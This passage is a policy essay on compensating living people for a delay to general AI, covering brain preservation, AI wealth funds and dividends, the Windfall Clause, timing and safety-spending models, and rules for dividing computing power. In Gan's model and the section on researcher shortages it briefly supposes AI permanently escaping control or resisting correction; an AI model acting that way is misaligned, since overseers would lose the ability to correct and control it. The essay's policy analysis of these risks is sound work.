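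Storing brains would be easy. In two-litre containers, the brains of everyone who dies worldwide in a year would take up about 124,000 cubic metres, about the size of one large refrigerated warehouse.

Some researchers are working on methods that need less cold and less labour. *Refactoring cryonics as structural brain preservation* proposes focusing on keeping the brain's structure intact rather than on low temperature itself. *Aldehyde-based cryopreservation of whole brains* describes a way to soak an already fixed brain in gradually stronger antifreeze before cooling it. Soaking a human brain takes about ten months, and ice damages the tissue if technicians hurry, but nobody has to supervise the process. The brain would still need good fixation soon after death, so the slow method saves labour only on the later steps.

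In an online debate about speeding up AI, one supporter of acceleration did not think very cheap cryonics would change much, because he could not realistically persuade everyone he cares about to sign up, and because curing ageing would also spare people the misery of growing old and ill. His opponent did not think cryonics changed the overall case much either, but suggested that a very cheap version could save lives at about a twentieth of the present cost, and might then do more good than faster AI even for people who care mostly about the living.

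If a quarter of preserved people return, preservation would have to cost about $1,200 a person to match the best malaria programmes, which save a life for around $5,000, and about $60 to be twenty times better. In a mass programme, fixative and freezer space might cost close to $1,200 a person, but a surgical team on call would probably cost more than $60 by itself. The opponent may be right about the arithmetic, but a low price doesn't settle whether the offer would persuade people, since most people who can already afford cryonics don't buy it.

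Research on vitrification might also help living patients. ATP-Bio's *From Brain Preservation to Organ Banking* emphasises that the most immediate use of vitrification is in storing organs and tissues for transplants. A government could therefore pay for the research early in a delay without first deciding whether revival will ever work.

### Would it be the same person?

Genetic Literacy Project's *What makes us human?* describes using the information in someone's preserved brain to create a new, artificial body, and raises the question "Would this then be 'you'?" The new person would remember the old life and feel sure of having survived. But a computer could run two copies from the same scan, and both would feel equally sure. They can't both be the person who died, since they are two different people.

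The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded from cases like this that identity isn't what matters in survival. On his view, people have what they should care about if their memories and character continue, even in more than one copy. Others think a person is a living organism, or a particular brain, and that an emulation would be a new person with copies of the original person's memories. Neither survey settles this. Zeleznikow-Johnston says the neuroscientists were not asked whether an emulation would be conscious or would continue the original person's identity.

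This disagreement matters especially on a person-affecting view, because if the emulation is somebody new, the person who died gets nothing. Someone who is only 50% confident that the emulation would be them should halve their recovery share. To break even on a five-year delay, they would need a share of about 37% before halving, instead of 18%.

Reviving the original brain largely avoids the problem of copies. In some heart operations, surgeons cool the patient until all brain activity stops, and nobody doubts that the same person wakes up. This is a reason to prefer vitrification without fixation, which might leave a brain capable of living again, though no one has yet shown that it keeps a large brain traceable. The evidence that fixation does so is much better, but a person preserved that way seems more likely to return as an emulation. People who doubt that they would survive as an emulation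 therefore have a reason to choose vitrification without fixation, despite the weaker evidence for traceability.

### Would anyone bring them back?

People preserved during a five-year delay would have died recently enough that most of their children, partners and friends would still be alive when it ended. This weakens an objection that critics of cryonics often raise, that people in a distant century would have little reason to revive strangers. The preserved would also be few compared with the living. Even if teams preserved everyone who died, five years of deaths at the present rate would come to about 310 million people, or less than 4% of the world's population.

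A successful launch should also make revival affordable, though the people in charge would still have to choose to pay for it. The preserved are legally dead, so they can't own property or sue anyone who breaks a promise to them. A serious offer would need a law requiring governments to attempt revival, a protected fund for storage, and trustees to act for the preserved.

### A small chance as compensation

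A recovery share of 18% offsets a five-year delay only on average. Most people in the base example survive the delay and gain from the safer launch, which makes up for much of what the dying lose. Someone with a terminal illness can't expect those gains without preservation.

For a patient who is certain to die during the five-year delay, an immediate launch with a 20% risk offers about 1,120 expected years of life. The delay raises the chance of a successful launch to 88%, but the patient benefits only if revived. The chance of revival would have to be 91% for the patient to do as well as under an immediate launch. At 25%, preservation offers about 310 expected years. That is much better than nothing, but a patient who understood the figures would still prefer the immediate launch.

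## Sharing the wealth and services that AI produces

Medicine and preservation improve people's chances of benefiting from the launch. Governments could also compensate people by making the years before or after the launch more comfortable. During the delay, they could pay everyone a share of what today's AI earns, or they could guarantee everyone a share of what general AI produces if the launch succeeds. The payments would reach people who die before the delay ends, while the guarantee would benefit only those who live to see a successful launch, though there might be far more to share.

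### Public wealth funds and dividends

A public wealth fund owns shares or other assets on behalf of citizens and can pay them part of the returns. Alaska has had one, built on oil money, since the 1970s, and it paid each eligible resident $1,000 in 2025. OpenAI proposed a national fund for AI in April 2026. AI companies would supply part of the starting money, and the returns would go directly to American citizens, according to Fortune (2026). Tech Policy Press called the fund's mechanisms vague. OpenAI has since offered the government between 1% and 5% of its shares, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*.

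President Trump called for an American sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, as American Action Forum notes, and by June 2026 he was discussing voluntary government stakes in AI companies. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion. If a fund paid out 5% of that each year, every American would get about $9.

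Senator Sanders wants a much larger, compulsory stake. His American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would require certain AI companies to make a one-time transfer of half their equity to a fund run by a seven-member commission with voting rights and board seats. The fund would hold about $7 trillion and pay each American about $1,000 a year at first, according to McNeal's *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* (2026). The proposal also includes money for housing and other public needs (Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026)). The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) warns that companies or their shareholders may challenge the law in court if it passes, and notes that the White House had published no details of its own plan by July.

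None of these payments depends on a delay, and a delay would probably shrink them. Investors value AI companies largely for the profits they expect from more capable systems, so a long delay would lower share prices. Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence would therefore reduce the value of the fund he proposed three months earlier. If the fund lost half its value, the dividend would fall to about $500.

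A public stake could even turn the recipients against a delay, since the delay would cost them money. Axios makes a similar point about the government, which would have a financial reason to help AI companies grow. Windfall Trust's *How Trump and Sanders would take AI stocks* adds that officials might weaken other regulation to protect AI profits, or shield companies the government partly owns from new competitors.

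Anthropic suggests capital accounts and wage insurance now, but payments resembling a basic income only if unemployment reaches unprecedented levels, according to Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions*. If a delay kept people in their jobs, those payments would not start.

A dividend meant as compensation should instead pay a fixed sum for each year of delay, out of general taxation or a diversified investment fund. Windfall Trust recommends diversification for another reason: the profits from AI may go to chip suppliers or to businesses that use AI, rather than to the companies that build it.

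### Free access to AI services

Governments could also give people AI services instead of cash. Sam Altman suggested in 2024 that everyone might one day receive a share of computing power to use, sell or donate. ECIPE, a European think tank, is studying what a "Right to AI" would involve, with backing from OpenAI. Estonia started giving secondary-school students access to AI tools in 2025, and that November OpenAI made one of its paid subscriptions free for a year in India.

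Free access to AI models suits a delay better than shares in AI companies do. A government could buy everyone access to the best existing model even while it stopped companies from training a stronger one, and a free tutor or medical adviser would still be useful if share prices fell. The benefit would be worth less than the price of a subscription, though, because anyone with a phone can already use a fairly good model for free. About 2.2 billion people had no internet access in 2025 and would need a connection first.

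### The Windfall Clause

The best-known plan for sharing later gains is a promise that companies make before they know whether they will ever have to keep it. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, propose that AI companies commit themselves to giving away part of any extremely large future profits. The share rises with a company's profits as a percentage of world output, in the same way as income tax brackets:

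| Part of profits, as a share of world output | Share the company gives away |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In their example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It would owe nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.4 trillion and 20% of the remaining $2.3 trillion, or $488 billion in all. With about ten billion people in the world by then, that is roughly $49 each. The clause would pay for a comfortable life only in far more extreme cases. If one company earned half of world output, it would owe nearly $6,000 a person.

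Signing early costs a company little because such profits are unlikely. If the chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060 is 1%, and the company discounts future costs at 10% a year, the promise costs it about $650 million today. O'Keefe and colleagues compare this with the largest corporate donor of 2015, which gave about $414 million in the same 2010 dollars.

They accept that taxes might be better overall, but a clause needs only the agreement of individual companies, and it can send money across borders, which national taxes rarely do. They also worry that companies would use accounting tricks or refuse to pay. For a similar purpose, OpenAI once capped its investors' returns and gave anything above the cap to its nonprofit parent. It dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025.

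The clause would pay almost nothing during a delay. World output is now roughly $120 trillion, so a company that made $200 billion a year would owe $800 million, or about ten cents for each person alive.

### How much delay a more comfortable wait buys

Bostrom's Appendix C brings q₀ and q₁, the quality of a year of life before and after the launch, into the timing model. With ρ as the discount rate, define

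A = q₀/(m₀ + ρ) and C = q₁/(m₁ + ρ).

A is the value of living on without general AI, and C is the value of life after a successful launch. The risk at which present people would want to launch is

p* = (1 − A/C) × (m₀ + ρ)/(m₀ + ρ + r).

Suppose the discount rate is 3%, safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, and life after the launch is twice as good as now (q₀ = 1, q₁ = 2). Then A is 18.2, C is 65.1 and p* is 24.7%. If life during the delay is 50% better than now (q₀ = 1.5), p* falls to 19.9%. For people who face a 50% risk today, this improvement lengthens the preferred delay only from 6.7 to 8.7 years.

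The effect is small because a comfortable wait improves only the waiting years. When the risk has fallen to 24.7%, one more year of waiting gives people that year of life, plus extra safety worth about 1.7 years at today's quality. They also lose about 2.7 such years, because some die before the launch and the others get their better life later. Making the waiting year 50% better adds only half a year at today's quality to the benefits, and safety work reduces the risk by less each year as the risk falls.

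It would also take a lot of money to make people's lives 50% better. American agencies value preventing a death at $11.5 million. Spread over 40 remaining years, that is nearly $290,000 a year, about five times the $60,000 an average American spends. Economists often assume that each doubling of spending adds the same amount to wellbeing. On these figures, a doubling makes a year of life about 14% better, so making it 50% better would take a twelvefold rise in spending.

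The table uses this conversion for an average American, with life after the launch fixed at twice today's quality.

| What people get during the delay | Preferred delay, 50% risk | Break-even delay, 50% risk | Break-even delay, 20% risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 6.7 years | 6.7 years | None |
| $1,000 a year | 6.7 years | 7.1 years | None |
| $25,000 a year | 6.9 years | 9.2 years | None |
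| Life half as good again (about $670,000 a year) | 8.7 years | 18 years | 3 weeks |
| $1.6 million a year | 9.5 years | 22 years | 1.7 years |
| Death rate halved, no money | 9.5 years | 20 years | 1.7 years |

Sanders's $1,000 would lengthen the preferred delay by about four days and the break-even delay by about five months. At a 20% risk, neither $1,000 nor $25,000 would persuade people to wait at all. To break even on a five-year delay, they would need life during the wait to be 94% better, almost as good as the life they expect afterwards.

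The two larger cash sums come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes how the United States and China agree to slow AI down and then hold it at the level of the best human minds for about ten years. AI takes over most office work, and a "citizen's dividend" rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. Only the 2035 sum would compensate people for as long a delay as halving the death rate would. The scenario delays superintelligence, AI far beyond any human, rather than general AI. Companies would have to build general AI first and keep it under control, so the dividend couldn't be offered in return for delaying general AI itself.

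### Promises of later wealth

People who expect a richer life after the launch have more reason to hurry. If a promise raised the quality of that life from twice today's to four times today's, the highest risk at which they would launch would rise from 24.7% to 29.5%. With a 50% risk today, they would want to wait 5.0 years instead of 6.7. Bostrom points out that this effect has a limit, because people still want a good chance of reaching the later life, however good it is. They would never launch at a risk above 34.3%, and with a 50% risk today they would still want to wait at least 3.6 years.

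This assumes that people receive the money whenever the launch happens. A government could instead guarantee a share only if people accept the delay. Suppose they fear an even chance that an early launch would leave them with long lives but none of the new wealth. Life after that launch would be worth 1.5 on average, and a guarantee would raise it to 2. If everyone got the guarantee with or without the delay, the preferred delay at a 50% risk would fall from 8.0 years to 6.7. If it came only with the delay, people who put the risk at 20% would break even on a wait of about 13 years. No dividend in the table makes nearly as long a wait acceptable at that risk, because the guarantee improves all the years after the launch rather than just the few before it.

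The conditions attached to a promise matter more than its size. A promise to share the wealth AI produces after a late launch would persuade people to accept the delay only if they believed an early launch would leave them out, and it is hard to see why voters would demand a share after a late launch but not after an early one. They would also have to trust a government or company to keep its word many years later. People who die during the delay would receive nothing, unless they could leave their share to their children.

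### Who should get the money

The old and the sick have the least time to wait for the odds of a successful launch of general AI to improve, and the poor have less to lose if it fails and more to gain if it succeeds. Bostrom argues that anyone who gives extra weight to the worst off should therefore favor an earlier launch than someone who counts everybody equally. He adds that poorer countries have younger populations, which narrows but does not close the gap in remaining years of life between rich and poor.

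This is a good reason not to pay everyone the same, though Bostrom doesn't apply it to compensation. If the starting risk is 20%, a healthy 30-year-old with a 0.1% yearly risk of death would choose to wait about five years without payment. An 85-year-old with a 10% yearly risk of death would break even on a five-year delay only if life during it were six times as good as now. An equal dividend gives both the same amount, so much of it goes to people who need no compensation.

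Cash works well for the poor. An extra $1,000 a year doubles what someone living on $1,000 can spend. At a 50% starting risk, that lengthens their preferred delay by five or six months, while the same sum adds four days for the average American. Cash may also keep more poor people alive. In Kenya, one-off payments of about $1,000 to poor households cut infant deaths by nearly half, according to a 2025 study by the economist Edward Miguel and colleagues. Sanders's fund would pay out about $350 billion a year. Divided among the roughly 800 million people in extreme poverty, that would be more than $400 each. Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust* describes a similar plan, in which a trust holds assets for all humanity and pays a basic income to the poorest first.

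Cash works badly for the old and the sick, because no realistic sum makes life six times as good. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over in which more than two thirds, if they had a year left to live, would give up at most a month of it in return for excellent health. People who value time that highly would probably prefer treatment, or a chance of revival, to a larger pension. Some might also accept a delay for the sake of their grandchildren, which is another reason to let people pass on a share of later gains.

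### Sharing between countries

Almost all plans for public stakes would pay only the citizens of one country, yet a delay would affect everyone. Divided among everyone in the world, the $350 billion from Sanders's fund would come to about $43 a person. Existing plans for international sharing are far smaller. In February 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a $3 billion fund to help developing countries build up their use of AI. That is less than 50 cents for each person in those countries.

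In Plan A, other countries agree to follow the American and Chinese rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth. The closest precedent for such a bargain is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, the treaty promised them:

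- the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful nuclear energy;
- cheap access to any benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers then hoped to use for digging canals and harbours;
- negotiations in good faith towards nuclear disarmament by the countries that had the weapons.

The restraint held better than many people had expected. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s, and today there are nine. American military protection and fear of neighbours also influenced countries' decisions about nuclear weapons, so the treaty was only part of the reason.

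The benefits were more modest. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out the inspections, has helped poorer countries set up radiotherapy for cancer, and it helped Zanzibar wipe out the tsetse fly, which spreads a deadly cattle disease. But its main fund for such projects receives only about $100 million a year for about 150 countries. About 30 countries have nuclear power stations, most of them fairly rich. Nobody benefited from the promise of peaceful explosions, which turned out to be useless. The nuclear powers have cut the world's stock of warheads from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000, but all five that the treaty recognises still have them, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in 2026.

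Countries that stayed outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty sometimes got its benefits anyway. India never joined, and in 1974 it tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporting countries responded by restricting sales of sensitive technology, including to treaty members that had kept their promises. In 2008 the same group of exporters gave India an exemption that let it buy reactors and fuel while keeping its weapons.

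An AI agreement could avoid some of these problems by stating how much it will pay and when, and by paying only countries that keep the rules. It should also start paying early. Astral Codex Ten cites the collapse of several arms-control agreements as a reason to expect that an AI deal would fail if it delivered nothing for fifty years.

India's reactor also shows that some things are riskier to share than others. A country that hosts a data centre could seize the chips to train its own models, whereas one that receives only money or access to a model running abroad gains much less ability to break the agreement. Plan A would let both superpowers inspect the data centres, but governments could start more quickly and safely with cash.

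## Safety work that reduces risk without a delay

The offers so far all compensate people for waiting, but AI companies and governments could also do more safety work without delaying the launch. A company could hire more people to study how its models misbehave, give these researchers more computing power and let outside experts test the results, while other teams keep building stronger models. If the work succeeds, it lowers the risk of extinction, as longtermists want, and nobody dies waiting for a delayed launch.

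Safety work that doesn't delay the launch especially helps the dying, whom the other concessions help least. For a patient who is certain to die during a five-year delay, cutting the risk of an immediate launch from 20% to 10% adds about 140 expected years of life. The delay would probably leave the patient worse off, even with preservation. Some conflict remains over who provides the money and computing power for the safety work.

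### Lower starting risk or faster progress

In the timing model, safety work can lower the starting risk, for example if good monitoring is ready before general AI arrives. It can also raise g, the yearly rate of safety progress, for example if more researchers work on it.

If the starting risk in the base example were 10% instead of 20%, it would be below the 18.6% threshold for waiting, and present people would prefer to launch immediately. Another year of safety work would raise the chance of success only from 90% to 91%, while one person in forty would die during that year. If the starting risk stayed at 20% but g doubled from 10% to 20%, present people would wait 3.2 years instead of 0.7, because each year would remove more of the risk. They would then launch at a risk of (0.025 − 0.0007)/(0.025 + 0.223), or 9.8%.

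| Safety work | Preferred delay | Risk at launch | Expected years of life | Break-even delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No extra work | 0.7 years | 18.6% | 1,121 | 0.7 years |
| Starting risk halved | None | 10.0% | 1,260 | 7.2 years |
| Yearly progress doubled | 3.2 years | 9.8% | 1,169 | 7.7 years |
| Both | 5 weeks | 9.8% | 1,260 | 8.6 years |

Halving the starting risk leads to almost the same risk at launch as doubling the rate of safety progress. But present people gain 139 years from the lower starting risk and only 48 from faster progress, because halving the starting risk gets them the lower risk three years sooner.

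Longtermists may prefer faster safety progress to a lower starting risk, even if present people prefer the reverse. Suppose the starting risk is 50% and present people choose the launch date. Halving the starting risk to 25% shortens their preferred delay from 9.4 years to 2.8, but the risk at launch is still 18.6%, because they use the whole safety gain to launch earlier. Doubling the rate of safety progress shortens the delay only to 7.3 years and lowers the risk at launch to 9.8%. Safety work avoids this conflict only if the launch date stays the same.

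Faster progress lengthens the preferred delay only when the starting risk is below about 33%. Above that, people reach an acceptable risk sooner and stop waiting. The longer delay also depends on the base example's high death rate. At the actual rate of 0.76% a year, doubling the speed of progress shortens the preferred delay from 11 years to 8.5, even with a 20% starting risk, and cuts the risk at launch from about 6% to 3%.

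Safety work, unlike medicine, can compensate present people for only a limited delay. Even if it removed the risk completely, present people in the base example would break even on a delay of about nine years. Once the risk was gone, there would also be no reason to ask them to wait.

### What safety is worth to people now alive

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks how much people should pay to make it safer. He starts from the roughly $10 million that American agencies spend to prevent a death. At that price, avoiding a 1% chance of dying is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American GDP per person.

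In his model, people divide their income between consumption and safety for ten years. At the end of that time, AI kills everyone with probability

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx),

where x is safety spending, δ₀ is the risk if they spend nothing, φ is the share of the risk that money can remove, and α measures how well the money works. People should keep spending until the last dollar adds as much to their expected future as it would to their present enjoyment. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, this gives

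s/(1 − s) = (effect of spending) × (risk) × (value of remaining life),

where the effect is the percentage fall in risk from 1% more spending, and the value of life is a multiple of yearly consumption, about 180 for the average American.

Jones's main case assumes a 1% risk, of which spending can remove at most 0.5 percentage points. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove 0.25 points. He finds that the country should spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. The next table shows the results of changing one assumption at a time.

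| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP | Risk left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main case | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| Danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| Future people count a little | 29.5% | 0.56% |

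All but the last row exclude future generations. Jones also tried ten million random combinations of assumptions, again for people who care only about themselves. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two thirds of cases. In the rest, it was usually zero, because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. For example, people should spend nothing if the starting risk is 0.1% and the other assumptions are those of the main case.

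To give future people some weight, Jones adds one future population as large as the present one and values each life in it at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old. Average spending then rises to 18.4% of GDP, and the share of cases with no spending falls to 15%. Longtermists would give the future much more weight and want to spend far more, but someone who counts only living people already has reason to spend a great deal.

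The weak point is that nobody has measured how much the money would reduce the risk. Jones's main case doesn't assume an especially large effect. If the starting risk were 20%, as in the timing example, spending 1% of GDP a year for ten years would lower it only to 19.3%. Under his equation, the optimal spending would then be about 46% of GDP a year, which would lower the risk to 10.4%. No country would adopt such a budget, but the figure shows that halving a 20% risk could be worth an enormous amount to the living.

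Growiec and Prettner reach a similar conclusion in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). They find that even under AI researcher Yann LeCun's very low risk estimates, society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid the danger. They call the present underinvestment in safety "colossal". But their calculation assumes that the payment removes the risk entirely, so it estimates the value of safety without estimating how much safety the money would buy. Jones's estimates are more useful for setting a budget because they allow for spending that fails.

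### Actual spending

One per cent of American GDP is about $300 billion a year. In an October forum post, *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, Impatient_Longtermist (2025) used Jones's figures to argue that safety gets less than a thousandth of the funding it should. A column in DT Next, an Indian newspaper, put actual spending at 0.03% of what Jones said could be justified. If that means 0.03% of the $300 billion, it is about $90 million.

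AI companies probably spend much more on safety by now. Anthropic estimates that about 6% of its research computing went to safety in one week of 2026, and it spent $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter. If research took about 75% of that, safety would have used roughly $250 million in the quarter, or $1 billion a year. The estimate depends on how staff labelled their work in a single week, but one company's safety computing alone may now cost several times more than the $90 million, though only 1/300 of Jones's 1%.

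Companies have promised much more than this. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligence, but dissolved the team responsible for that work less than a year later. In 2024 a group of leading AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

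### Rules for dividing computing power

An AI company uses its chips to serve customers, to develop stronger models and to study safety. A government could require it to use more of them for safety research. If the company took those chips from serving customers, they would get slower or weaker services, but development would continue at full speed. Taking chips from the teams developing stronger models would slow progress toward general AI.

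The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) suggests requiring companies to use at least 70% of their computing power for outside customers and at least 25% for safety, which leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. Without the 70% minimum, companies could meet the safety requirement by taking computing power from customers. The proposal is therefore mainly a way to slow development, though it also adds safety work.

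The AI Futures Project expects regulators to have trouble telling safety research from capability research, since most projects will contain some of both. It would therefore make companies publish the results and most of the code, so a company that used its safety allowance to build a better model would be funding research that its competitors got free. Companies may respond by keeping their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, making the experiments less relevant. For this reason, the project would start with a minimum of about 5% of computing power and raise it if the work proved useful. Companies could also donate the computing power to safety charities.

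The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposed a more conditional rule in August 2026. Officials would work out which kinds of automated AI research are dangerous, and at what level. If a company passed that level, the government would encourage it to move staff and chips to safety research, defences against misuse, or serving customers and building new applications, which could include medical ones. IFP says this need not slow innovation overall, and that AI might still improve much faster than it does today. But people would wait somewhat longer for general AI, because the rule would take resources from the research most likely to produce it.

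IFP also wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tests AI models, at least $84 million a year. Better testing is a clear example of safety work that doesn't require a delay, and it would help enforce any of these rules.

### How far customers could pay

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), compares taking computing power from customers with taking it from capability research. Gan models the 18 months between AI that can do all of a company's programming and AI that outperforms top experts at nearly all mental work. At full speed, the company gives 50% of its computing power to capability research, 45% to customers and 5% to safety, and has a 75% chance of permanently losing control of its AI. Most of these numbers are assumptions, and the 75% comes from an example by the AI Futures Project,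 so the results show what those judgments imply. Gan also runs the model with a starting risk of 25%.

In the model, the chance of disaster in any month is proportional to

[h(F) + k(F) × (speed of progress)] × e^(−S).

Here F is the AI's capability, h is the danger of having such a system in use, k is the danger of building a stronger one, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. New knowledge cuts all later danger by the same proportion, so researchers do the most good by learning early. Half of the usual learning happens without dedicated computing power, such as by watching how existing models behave. The other half grows with the square root of the share of computing power that safety receives. Doubling that share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

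Suppose customers give up 11.5% of the value they would have received over the 18 months, equivalent to about two months of service. If the company spreads the extra safety work evenly, safety gets 14.8% of its computing power and the risk falls from 75% to 58%. If it does more of the work early, safety starts with over a third of the computing power and drops back to 5% once AI is halfway to the final level, around month 15, and the risk falls to 51%. Neither schedule delays any stage of development. Safety work takes less from customers when it is done early, because the company has fewer chips and weaker models to offer them then.

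This trade is excellent for present people. They would give up some AI services, and the 24-percentage-point fall in risk would save an expected two billion lives. If the starting risk were 25%, the same rule would lower it to 14% and save about 900 million lives.

Each additional sacrifice by customers achieves less than the one before. The last two columns of the table below cover cases where the company can also slow capability research. They differ in whether customers can use the chips this frees up at the end of the 18 months.

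| Value that customers give up | No delay | Slowing allowed, customers can use the freed chips | Slowing allowed, customers can't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11.5% | 51.0% | 51.0%, almost no delay | 50.1%, two weeks' delay |
| 34.5% | 36.0% | 33.9%, one month | 28.2%, 2.3 months |
| 69.1% | 30.0% | 21.1%, 2.8 months | 14.5%, 5.1 months |

If customers can use the freed chips, a delay harms them more because they have to wait for a large improvement in service. Taking a small amount of computing power from them for safety work then does less harm than slowing research. Slowing research does less harm if customers can't use the chips, or if capability research already takes more than about 64% of a company's computing power, since each further chip then adds less speed. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73% of its computing spending in the first half of 2026 went on research, internal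 work and free users. On that evidence, Gan concludes that companies should make room for extra safety work by slowing capability research, not by taking computing power from customers, whose access is already limited.

That conclusion supports a delay, but Gan counts only the services lost by waiting, not the deaths. Including the deaths makes little difference here. A two-week delay means at most 2.5 million deaths, while the extra fall in risk from 51.0% to 50.1% would save an expected 75 million people. So although a rule that causes no delay avoids the most conflict, present people should sometimes prefer one that causes a very short delay.

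If safety research turns out to be useless, taking computing power from customers wastes some services but leaves the risk unchanged. Slowing development can increase the risk, because people spend more months living with dangerous systems without learning anything. In Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety that delay development by a year would raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points if the research is useless.

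### Too few researchers

More money wouldn't quickly increase the number of experienced safety researchers. In 2025 Stephen McAleese, who tracks the field, estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety. Jones's 1% of American GDP would come to $500 million a year for each of them. Much of the money would have to go on chips, and each additional chip helps less than the one before. In Gan's model, moving all of a company's computing power to safety would give safety researchers twenty times the usual amount, but they would learn only 2.7 times as fast.

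Companies could retrain their capability researchers for safety work, since they already have many of the right skills. Development would slow while they were away, so this option would involve a delay. Training new people avoids that delay but takes years.

AI systems may relieve the shortage of safety researchers. IFP describes a project in which Anthropic's models and two human researchers each spent about five to seven days on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97% and the humans by 23%. But progress on that problem was easy to measure, which isn't true of many safety questions, such as whether a model would still behave well if it had the power to resist correction. AI systems that can do safety research also make capability research easier to automate.

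### Safety research that makes AI more capable

A method for making models follow instructions reliably also makes them more useful, and a company can use it in its next model. The AI Futures Project assumes that safety research speeds up development about a fifth as much as an equal amount of capability research. At that rate, this speedup adds little risk when customers pay. In one of Gan's tests, with 14.5% of computing power going to safety, it raises the remaining risk only from 58.1% to 58.7%.

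The spillover from safety research to capability research matters more under a strict slowdown. The AI Futures Project's minimum shares leave 5% of computing power for capability research, and a fifth of the 25% for safety adds the equivalent of another 5%. With Gan's other assumptions, the 18 months would become 33 without the spillover and 28 with it, so safety research would undo a third of the delay.

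Some safety work, such as protecting a model from theft or training independent evaluators, does little to make the next model smarter. Governments that want to avoid speeding up AI could fund such work first, though it may not solve the harder problem of giving AI the right goals.

### Problems that need time or stronger models

Extra computing power can't replace a year of watching how a model behaves in the world. In Gan's main case, half of safety learning comes with time alone. If the share were nine tenths, extra chips would achieve little, and slowing capability research would be the cheaper way to reduce risk, even if customers could use every chip it freed. If safety research were only a quarter as productive as Gan assumes, the risk at full speed would be 98%, and the evenly spread rule would lower it only to 97%.

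Researchers may also need access to stronger models. If safety progress is fastest once a system capable of general AI exists, as Bostrom expects, earlier work may not apply to that system. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* examines this by varying the date of a one-year pause for safety research. If knowledge keeps its value, the best time to pause is at the beginning. If half of that knowledge becomes obsolete by the end and research becomes three times as productive, the best time is about nine months in.

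Doing safety work early without a pause faces the same problem, although Gan finds that it is still the better choice unless research becomes more than about three times as productive over the 18 months. Even if knowledge keeps its value, a pause reduces risk much more. A year's pause at the beginning, with the computing power from capability research moved to safety, lowers the risk from 75% to 15%, compared with 51% under the no-delay rule, in which customers lose two months of service. At most 62 million people would die during that year, while the lower risk would save an expected three billion, so people who believe Gan's numbers should want the pause for their own sake.

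## Comparing packages with the best single pace

If longtermists and present people bargain only over the launch date, they soon reach a point where one side can gain only at the other's expense. In the timing model's base example, where a launch today carries a 20% risk, they reach it after about eight months of delay. Each further month still lowers the risk of extinction but shortens present people's expected lifespan. Present people may accept a longer delay if it comes with better medicine or more safety work.

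### Bargaining over several issues

Suppose two countries are negotiating over tariffs and pollution. Getting its way on tariffs is worth 3 points to one country and 1 to the other, and the values are reversed for pollution. Splitting both issues evenly gives each country 2 points, but if each gives way completely on the issue it cares less about, each gets 3. Harvard's Program on Negotiation calls this logrolling, and points out that negotiators need to know the other side's priorities as well as their own.

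James Sebenius, who studied international negotiations at Harvard, found that adding issues can create or widen the range of deals both sides would accept, but can also shrink or eliminate it. Voters who would accept a two-year delay might reject it if it came with a large new tax to fund drug research.

Cash can also work better than logrolling. *Trade and Environment* simulates negotiations between rich and poor countries and finds that bargaining over both issues together produces joint gains, but significantly worse results than letting countries pay each other. Cash has less of an advantage in bargaining over AI, because average Americans would each need about $1.6 million a year to accept as long a delay as they would if their death rate were halved.

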